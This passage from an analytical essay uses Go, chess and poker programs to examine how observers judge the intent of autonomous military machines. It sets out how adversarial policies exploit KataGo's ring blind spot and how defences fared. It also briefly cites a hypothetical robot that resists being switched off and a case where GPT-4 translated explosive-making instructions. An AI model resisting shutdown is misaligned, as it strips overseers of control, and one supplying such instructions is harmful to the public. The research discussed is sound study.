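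That test has a weakness, since the program playing White had missed the idea behind White's best move. luigi (2018) adds on another forum that Leela Zero did not find the better reply at move 79 either. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) gives firmer support, reporting that KataGo, a stronger program, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78.

The wedge therefore probably worked because AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly, not because it refuted AlphaGo's position. If Leela Zero's result is right, even the reply at move 79 was not fatal, and AlphaGo lost the game through later moves. After four years of better software, it is fairly clear that AlphaGo blundered, but less clear exactly when it lost the game.

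### A group of stones dies in the fifth game

Two days later, the commentators faced the same puzzle. AlphaGo, now White, was fighting in the lower right corner, and several live commentators had found a way for its stones to escape and perhaps settle the game at once. Instead, at move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that left the whole group dead. Redmond, quoted in Hassabis's account of the match, traced the problem to move 48 and thought it looked like the mistake in the fourth game. The account does not settle whether it was a mistake or "a creative and effective new move".

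Fan (2016), in *Challenge Match*, used AlphaGo's own data and found that its estimated chance of winning had "barely changed" during the sequence. He concluded that the program had not become confused, as it had two days before. He also found that the dead stones made possible a strong move at the bottom of the board that would have failed earlier. By move 68, AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70 per cent. Lee, pleased with his unexpected gain, then defended at move 79, where Fan thinks he would normally have pushed out into the centre. AlphaGo won after 280 moves.

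The flat estimate is poor evidence that the sequence was sound, because AlphaGo's estimate had also stayed flat for eight moves after its error in the fourth game. Fan concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game, and calls its choice foolish to someone looking for the best move. Hassabis, quoted in DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, said afterwards that AlphaGo seemed to have made "quite a big mistake" early on. The sequence was most likely a real error, but AlphaGo still won, with some help from Lee's play, so the final result could not reveal it.

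### Absurd play that beats a superhuman program

*Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee said after his win that he had found weaknesses in the software. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, later searched for such weaknesses systematically by training an adversary, a program whose only task was to beat KataGo. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of through self-play, and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights.

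Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a new, far more troubling adversary. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits (steps of tree search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

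In a typical game, the adversary begins with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary then builds a small group in one corner that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that Wang and colleagues think even someone with a few months' experience might find. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the ring and wins. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

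KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information round the ring without detecting that it has come back to the start. It would then count the same empty neighbouring points several times and rate the ring as very safe.

The adversary is otherwise a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public, a Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Yet it almost always beats one superhuman opponent, with play that is absurd by ordinary standards. This complicates the definition of an unfamiliar strong move, because whether a move raises the chance of winning depends on the opponent, as it did to a lesser degree with Lee's wedge.

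A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wu began adding positions with such rings to KataGo's training in December 2022. They made up about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games, but within months the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

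In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. For the second, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it, repeating this for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch by self-play, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program.

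| Defence | What the new attacker exploited | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | A ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | A needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
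| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and resisting any one fixed attack took little compute. But a slightly different ring, which a person would handle in the same way, fooled a program that had trained against thousands of other rings.

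Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the type of network caused the failure, and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents that are as strong as it is and judge positions the same way may never have to learn about a position they all misjudge. If so, self-play can produce weaknesses that human players don't have, as well as moves they don't expect.

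These games are a clear exception to the second premise. Any reasonably skilled amateur watching KataGo fail to respond to the ring can see the mistake and say what it should do instead. An observer who understands the situation can sometimes recognise a machine's simple error better than the machine can. The moves in AlphaGo's fourth and fifth games were harder to judge because even professionals had trouble working out the consequences.

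### How much one odd move tells an observer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what an observer can conclude when the move itself is too hard to judge. Suppose there are three explanations for any move: a sound plan, a misjudgement by a system that is working normally, or a technical fault such as a bad sensor. For each explanation E,

P(E | odd) = P(E) × P(odd | E) / P(odd)

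P(E) is how often that explanation applies to the system's moves in general, which the observer has to estimate from the system's record. P(odd | E) is how often a move with that explanation looks odd. P(odd) is the share of all moves that look odd, which is the sum of P(E) × P(odd | E) over the three explanations.

Suppose a system with a mixed record makes 10,000 moves, of which 9,400 are sound, 500 are misjudgements and 100 are faults. If 2 per cent of the sound moves look odd, along with 30 per cent of the misjudgements and 60 per cent of the faults, then 188 sound moves, 150 misjudgements and 60 faults look odd. Sound moves therefore make up 47 per cent of the 398 odd-looking moves.

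The same odd move means something quite different if the system has a better or worse record:

| Record (sound / misjudged / faulty) | Sound plan, given one odd move | Misjudgement | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (99% / 0.8% / 0.2%) | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Mixed (94% / 5% / 1%) | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Poor (80% / 15% / 5%) | 18% | 49% | 33% |

The commentators in AlphaGo's fourth game were reasoning roughly as in the top row. The program had won three games with moves they had questioned, so they gave it the benefit of the doubt. This was reasonable even though it proved wrong, because a conclusion that is right 85 per cent of the time is still wrong about once in seven. By the fifth game they had seen AlphaGo collapse, and Redmond compared the new sequence to that collapse.

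The estimate depends as much on the other inputs as on the record. If 6 per cent of the system's sound moves look odd, rather than 2 per cent, the chance of a sound plan given the mixed record rises to 73 per cent. Self-play could plausibly increase the share of sound moves that look odd, but nobody has counted such moves for a military system.

A second odd move may not help much, because odd moves come in runs. An unfamiliar plan takes several moves to carry out, and a collapse like AlphaGo's also lasts several moves. If, after one odd move, another is equally likely under all three explanations, the chance of a sound plan in the mixed case stays at 47 per cent. If the second move's oddness were independent of the first, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. To learn more, the observer needs something that one explanation predicts and the others don't, such as a loss of radio contact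 just before the manoeuvre, or the same manoeuvre appearing again in a different place.

### What a crisis offers in place of a better engine

Go players eventually got a stronger evaluator in KataGo, and near the end of a game they can sometimes use an exact solver, which is better still. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests the program's endgame moves against such a solver. Even a strong evaluator can be wrong, though. Wang and colleagues found positions that KataGo failed to solve after a billion visits. They also built a position that a person playing Black can always win by following a simple rule, but when KataGo plays itself from there, Black loses 40 per cent of the time.

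A crisis manager has no comparable way to check a rival's manoeuvre. A Go engine works from the full rules, the exact board position and a known objective for both sides, which is to win. Analysts can simulate a manoeuvre, but they would have to guess the equivalents, including the rival's goal. Even if they decided that the manoeuvre was a sound plan, they would not know whether it was an attack, and a manoeuvre caused by a misjudgement or a fault can also kill people.

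Even in games, the final result is a weaker guide to whether a move was an error than it seems, as AlphaGo's win in the fifth game showed. In a crisis, officials also have to decide before they know the result, and their decision can change it. If an official has a drone shot down, nobody finds out whether it was about to turn back. Watching its flight path for a few more minutes would sometimes settle the question, but the official has to accept the risk that the drone is attacking.

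The quickest answer in the fourth game came from DeepMind, when Hassabis told the public during play that AlphaGo was in trouble. A rival government could make a similar announcement about its own machine, but it would have a motive to call a deliberate probe a malfunction, and it might not yet know what had happened. Even DeepMind's engineers, who had AlphaGo's data and no reason to hide the mistake, were still working out the cause at breakfast the next day.

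## What experts understood once they could study the machine

DeepMind's engineers could not explain AlphaGo's collapse overnight, but over the following years players and researchers learned a good deal about how such programs play. The argument's third premise is that an observer cannot work out the purpose of an unfamiliar manoeuvre in the time available. Testing this premise requires knowing how much people came to understand, how long they took and what help they had.

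### What players took from the games

Chess players had little to study at first. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, recount that DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. In January 2019, about 13 months after the first games came out, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published the book *Game Changer*, with many more games and detailed analyses of experiments with the program. By June, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was calling AlphaZero his hero and saying he had become "a very different player in terms of style".

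Players can adopt a new style without understanding the ideas behind it. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves made by elite players and their opponents between 1985 and 2021 with those recommended by a recent version of Stockfish. They found no significant improvement among the very best players after programs like AlphaZero arrived. Chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for about a decade, which may have left them less to gain. The analysis leaves out the first ten moves of each game, so it would miss new ideas in the opening.

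Go professionals had no program stronger than themselves to learn from until AlphaGo, and they changed more. Choi and colleagues, as summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, found that the quality of players' moves held steady until a free program of the new kind appeared in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a total gain of about two points. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In a related study, Shin and colleagues found that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This suggests that practising with the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers may also have had less time for Go.

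Some of the improvement could be copying, because a player can memorise a move without knowing what it is for. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero.

Human openings changed less than the fame of AlphaGo's play would suggest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He compared how often players chose each pair of first moves in one period and the next, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of choices differ more. The divergence jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its level from before AlphaGo. He also mapped games by their first 50 moves and found no new clusters after 2016. This suggests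 that human and machine openings were not very far apart to begin with, though it does not rule out more ideas like move 37, because one unusual stone among 50 would hardly shift a game on that map.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers at DeepMind also looked inside the program. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive blocks, and each block produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used a method called probing to test whether these activations contain ideas that chess players would recognise.

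A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a human concept, such as whether a player is in check or how safe the king is. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights using up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the formula on 30,000 others. They left AlphaZero unchanged. For comparison, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to a network with random weights. If a probe does much better on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read.

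Many human concepts passed this test, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Most became detectable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's forecast of the result, and by 128,000 steps the values were close to those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between earlier and later versions of the program before he saw these results, and noticed much the same order of learning. The program learned what pieces were worth, then how to keep its king safe, and later which attacks would succeed.

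Much of what the network computes stayed unexplained. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later blocks must be choosing moves or computing something that was not on the researchers' list. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, detecting human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. Guessing on a yes-or-no concept is 50 per cent accurate if both answers are equally common.

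A concept that researchers can read from a network may also play no part in its decisions. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates each side's mix of pieces, from the early blocks of AlphaZero's network. They could no longer read it by the last block, and the score had almost no influence on the program's forecast. Probes find correlations, and the researchers applied them only to the network, not to the tree search.

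### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

Probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts and tried to teach them to top players. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version's choice there probably depends on something it learned late in training.

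For each position, they took the line of play that the tree search rated best and a line that it had rated lower. They then looked for a concept vector v, a list of weights that tells the two lines apart:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the better and the worse line, and v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes most weights to zero. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the better line and (2, 1, 3) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 1, so the second activation is enough to separate the lines. All-zero weights also satisfy the formula but don't separate them. If the same weights separate better from worse lines in other positions, those positions are examples of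 the same concept.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. The concept passed if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A concept counted as new if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

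Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

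| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. One of the study's example positions shows the difficulty they faced. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king on f8, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back row so that White can move its pieces across the board and play on the other side. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

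An observer who saw only the queen move could hardly tell this plan from a loss of nerve. The purpose is much easier to see a few moves later, once other pieces have crossed the board. AlphaZero's calculated continuation shows those moves in advance, and the grandmasters learned from continuations of this kind. Verbal descriptions were less useful. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

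In another puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, then retreated to e3 when a pawn attacked it. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king and made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The sacrifice would have lost with the pawn on its original square. A drone that approaches a coast and turns back when challenged might likewise have achieved its purpose by getting the defenders to switch on their radar.

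After instruction, scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts were harder to teach, and that players may have overthought their answers. With four puzzles per concept, one lucky or unlucky answer changes a score by 25 percentage points. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for stranger moves without grasping any particular concept. The researchers could check for this in the computer pupil, which they also trained on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. They call the result a proof of concept.

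The scores before instruction matter most for the third premise. World champions with plenty of time found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the positions. But the researchers had picked these positions because they were unusual, so the figure overstates how puzzling the program normally is. The grandmasters also had to find a move, whereas a crisis manager has already seen the manoeuvre and has to work out its purpose, which may be easier.

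### Tracing a plan inside a network

Some researchers are now trying to trace how a network plans. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess network looks ahead to future moves within a single pass, without tree search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

Researchers have also studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), researchers altered a network's weights so that the activations representing its plan travelled farther before fading, and the network then solved a level. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researchers changed the mechanism and saw the play change. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Bush and colleagues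 (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also showed that the planning mechanisms they identified in Sokoban networks affect what the networks do.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines a chess network in which preferences learned in training can override the result of looking ahead. An analyst who found the plan inside such a network could therefore predict the wrong move from it, whether or not the plan counts as an intention.

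### The same methods applied to a rival's machine

The people in these studies worked under unusually good conditions. They knew what the machine was trained to do, and the rules never changed. They had thousands of its games and no time pressure, and many of them could use the program or look inside it.

Physics is the closest thing an aircraft has to a game's fixed rules. Its fuel limits how far it can fly and its weapons have a limited range, so an observer can rule out some purposes. But the limits that a government programs into the aircraft, such as how close it may fly to a foreign ship, are usually secret and can change quickly. The observer also cannot be sure what the aircraft's sensors have detected.

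Anyone looking at Qc1 could assume the retreat was supposed to help White win, and only had to work out how. A patrol drone's training objective might reward surviving, gathering information and keeping its distance from foreign forces, with weights known only to its developers. Any of these goals could make it turn away from a ship, but so could preparing to attack.

Outsiders studying a rival's machine would also have far fewer examples. In one comparison, Schut and colleagues used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games. The rival's machine can make millions of simulated flights in training, but outsiders see only its real flights, nearly all of them in peacetime. They may never have seen the manoeuvres that would matter most in a crisis.

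Access to the machine would be the hardest condition to replace. The Korean soldiers did not improve without it, and the grandmasters learned from continuations that only AlphaZero's search could provide. Even in chess, DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code, so many outsiders study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. A government could similarly train an imitation of a rival's machine in simulation.

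DeepMind trained AlphaZero several times, and the results indicate how much such an imitation would reveal. In their preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that human concepts developed in a remarkably consistent way across two training runs, but the moves were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, an old opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Of four trained networks, two gave one of these replies a probability of 86 to 89 per cent, and the other two gave it 2 to 5 per cent. Analysts with a good imitation might therefore learn which ideas the rival's machine could have found and still be wrong about which one it will use.

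The third premise is strongest on the question of time. Fan Hui said he grasped move 37 almost at once, but the more dependable kinds of understanding took months or years. In a crisis lasting weeks, analysts might make real progress in understanding a manoeuvre that the machine keeps repeating. An official with ten minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft would have to rely on what analysts had already worked out.

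### What intelligence services could know in advance

Before a crisis begins, intelligence services can follow a rival's tests and patrols for years by radar and satellite, intercept its communications and sometimes recover a crashed machine. If a drone has made the same sharp turn near a border 40 times and flown home each time, officials have good reason to expect it to fly home again. That may be enough for a crisis manager, even if nobody knows why the drone turns. People can also learn more than a machine's habits from its records. The Go expert who beat KataGo with the adversary's strategy had learned it by studying the adversary's games.

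Records help less with a manoeuvre that has never appeared before. Suppose a service has watched 300 patrols without seeing a particular turn. If the turn happened on one patrol in 100, the chance of never seeing it in 300 patrols would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The service can therefore be fairly confident that the turn is rarer than one in 100, provided the patrols were independent and conditions stay the same, which they do not in a crisis. When the turn does appear, the record will help the service recognise it as unusual but not work out its purpose.

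The record can also go out of date quickly. Developers can rewrite flight software during a series of flights, as the X-62A team did, and AlphaZero's opening preferences show that retraining a system with the same method can reverse a preference. An update need not change how the aircraft looks on radar, so analysts may not realise that the software has changed. A rival that knows it is being observed can repeat a harmless turn for months, until nobody reacts when the same turn begins an attack.

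## What "intent" means for a system trained by self-play

Even after watching a rival's drone for years, intelligence officers may still ask why it made a particular turn. With a human pilot, they would be asking about the pilot's reasons and orders. The question is harder for a system trained by self-play, because what its owners want, what its training rewarded and what it is doing at the moment can all differ.

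### A vessel turns towards a warship

Suppose a navy sends an uncrewed patrol vessel into a strait. The deployer's purpose is to watch foreign warships without provoking them. A simulator can't easily measure provocation, so the developers chose a score they could count as the training objective. The vessel's software earned a point for each minute it could track a warship and lost a hundred points if the vessel sank. It learned by playing both the vessel and the warship in millions of simulated encounters.

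An uncrewed vessel is tracking a warship four kilometres away. A cargo ship is about to pass between them and block the vessel's radar, so the vessel turns and heads for the warship at full speed, to pass behind its stern and keep tracking it from the other side. The warship's crew have not thought about the cargo ship, and they see a fast, uncrewed boat coming straight at them.

Here the government wants calm, the training objective doesn't include calm, and the plan is harmless but looks like a ramming attack. Another government could send the same vessel with the same software, hoping for a collision it could blame on the other side. Its purpose would be hostile, although the training objective and the plan would be the same.

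Crisis managers need different information for different decisions. The warship's captain, with a few minutes to decide whether to open fire, needs to know the plan because it determines whether the vessel will hit the ship. Officials in the capital deciding whether to protest or send reinforcements mostly need to know the deployer's purpose, because it shapes what the rival will do next. The training objective is useful mainly as a clue to the plan.

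The scoring rule can be a misleading clue to a system's intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end, because that was what it had learned to do. Similarly, if the warship was always the largest ship in the simulated strait, the patrol vessel might have learned to follow the largest ship, and in a real strait it might follow a tanker. An analyst who had stolen the developers' scoring rule could not predict this from the rule.

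### Treating the machine as if it had goals

People often predict what a machine will do by asking what it is trying to do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, an opponent traces the state of every component. From the design stance, the opponent works through the program. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out the most reasonable move for a player that has them. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complicated to predict from the first two stances, so the intentional stance was the opponent's best hope.

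*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as if it wants things. By that standard, the patrol vessel is trying to track the warship if this assumption predicts its movements well, and nobody has to settle whether the computer really wants anything.

Dennett acknowledged that the method can fail when the opponent doesn't know the machine's goals or information, when the goals don't single out one best move, or when the opponent is worse than the machine at finding that move. The Go commentators who saw move 37 knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, but they were not good enough at Go to see how the move would help it win.

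The captain's main difficulty is not knowing the vessel's goal. The vessel would turn towards the warship whether its goal was to ram the ship, track it or make it change course. The captain can use the intentional stance to tell these goals apart only once they would lead to different movements. At 20 knots, about 10 metres a second, the vessel would cover the four kilometres in roughly six and a half minutes. If a tracking vessel would turn aside only at 500 metres, the captain would have less than a minute left when the difference became visible. The captain can't use the stance to predict a jammed rudder, since using it means assuming that the machine is working properly.

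Dennett also observed that when a prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different goals, and only later doubt the person's rationality. In Go the goal is known and nothing is hidden, so observers doubt the move itself. At sea, an observer with the habit Dennett describes will keep assuming that the vessel is competent and look for an aim that explains the turn, such as ramming. However, Dennett was generalising from everyday life and did not test the habit on people watching military machines.

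### Would the vessel have turned anyway?

Other researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to software. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a simple test: an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. The test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would have planted it to kill either one alone, so by this test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice.

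Ward and colleagues build on this work. They define an agent as intending an outcome if some other act would have been just as good for it, had that act been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

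The test also works on the patrol vessel, using invented values. Suppose tracking the warship is worth 10, the danger of passing close to it is worth −2, and the fuel burned in the turn is worth −1. Turning is then worth 7 and holding course 0. The table shows what holding course would be worth if one effect of the turn happened anyway.

| Effect that happens even if the vessel holds its course | Value of holding course | At least as good as turning (7)? | Intended? |
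|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel keeps track of the warship | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The vessel passes close to the warship | −2 | No | No |
| The warship's crew take alarm | 0 | No | No |

So the vessel intends to keep track of the warship, and the near miss and the alarm are side effects. If training had rewarded making warships give way, the same turn would have had a different intention.

Ward and colleagues define direct intent, which covers only results that the agent wants and so excludes side effects, even one that sinks a ship. They contrast it with indirect intent, a legal notion that also covers almost certain side effects and under which a near miss could count as intended. Their own definition does include the means to an end. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to resist, and a vessel that jammed the warship's radar to get past would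 intend the jamming. Intent also depends on what the agent believes. If the software had mistaken the warship for a fishing boat, the vessel would not have intended to approach a warship.

The answer also depends on which alternatives the test considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay, one of which would impress his girlfriend and the other please his parents. He takes the first. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn money and to impress her, but if the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her. The captain wants to know why the vessel came so close when it could have kept track of the warship by circling at a safe distance, and comparing the turn with holding course does not answer that.

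All these calculations need the vessel's values, which the captain doesn't have. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a test that relies only on behaviour, in which someone brings about the outcome in another way and sees whether the agent changes what it does. By this test the CoinRun program did not intend to get the coin, because it still headed for the end of the level when the coin was placed right in front of it. The captain could try something similar by switching on the transponder that broadcasts the warship's position. If the vessel was closing in only to keep track of the warship, it would no longer need to get closer.

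The result could mislead the captain, though. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. This seems to show that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user, but Ward and colleagues suggest it may have recognised what the instructions were for only when the user named the explosive. The patrol vessel might likewise turn away because its software keeps clear of any ship with a transponder on, whatever the vessel had been doing before.

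The behavioural test is also guaranteed to match the original definition only if the agent responds optimally to every change in its surroundings. Even superhuman Go programs don't always do that. KataGo, for example, let its ring of stones die. A researcher can at least repeat the test hundreds of times with small variations, but the captain may get only one attempt.

### Why good players hide what they hold

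In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so a strong move puzzles the opponent only because the opponent can't calculate well enough. In games with hidden information, a player whose actions reveal that information will lose to anyone who notices, so good play has to conceal it.

Ferguson and Ferguson work through a simple case in *The Endgame in Poker*. Two players have each put, say, $50 into the pot. One of them, the bettor, draws a card that is certain to win or certain to lose, and only the bettor sees it. The bettor can check, and the better hand takes the pot, or bet $100, the size of the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in $100 as well.

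If the bettor bets only with winning cards, the opponent can fold every time and never lose more than the first $50. If the bettor bluffs too often, the opponent can profit by always calling. The best strategy makes calling and folding equally good for the opponent. Calling risks $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet, so it breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. That means the bettor should bluff once for every two bets with winning cards.

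Suppose 40 cards in 100 are winners, and the bettor bets with all 40 and with 20 of the 60 losing cards. An opponent who calls every bet wins $200 on 20 hands and loses $100 on the other 40, and so breaks even. The bet raises the opponent's estimate of the chance that the bettor holds a winning card from 40 to 67 per cent. If only 10 cards in 100 were winners, the bettor would bluff with five losing cards, and the estimate after a bet would still be 67 per cent. The opponent learns from the bet only that winning cards outnumber bluffs two to one, and would learn no more by knowing the bettor's whole strategy, as long as fewer than two-thirds of the cards are winners.

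The same reasoning gives the right number of bluffs for other bets:

bluffs for each winning hand = bet / (pot + bet)

| Size of bet | Bluffs per 100 winning hands | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent should fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the pot | 9 | 8% | 9% |
| Half the pot | 33 | 25% | 33% |
| The whole pot | 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 20 times the pot | 95 | 49% | 95% |

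A very large bet thus leaves the opponent close to even odds, provided that no more than about half the cards are winners.

The formal definitions of intention also fail to account for bluffs. Against an opponent who folds half the time, a bettor who bluffs with a losing card gains $50 half the time and loses $150 the other half, an average loss of $50. Checking also loses $50. Because checking is already as good as bluffing without any outcome being added to it, the bettor intended nothing by the bluff under either definition. Yet most people would say that a bluffer intends the opponent to fold. The reason for bluffing appears only in the strategy as a whole, because an observant opponent would stop calling if the bettor never bluffed.

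### From poker to Stratego

Libratus, which Scharre mentions for its enormous bets, learned this kind of balance by playing against itself. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that such a program has to mix its actions so that the opponent never learns too much about its cards. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead.

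People typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus bet anywhere from a tenth of the pot to far more than the pot, according to Sandholm and Brown (2017) in *Science AMA Series*, an online question session. Dong Kim, the most successful of the four professionals, said in an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that human players usually have one or two bet sizes. Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15, sometimes in situations where he had thought mixing made no sense. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that an odd bet size gives a player away if it is used with only one kind of hand. Libratus avoided this by balancing its bet sizes carefully, and it also varied them from one hand to the next. The professionals studied the day's hands each night but didn't find a strategy that consistently beat it.

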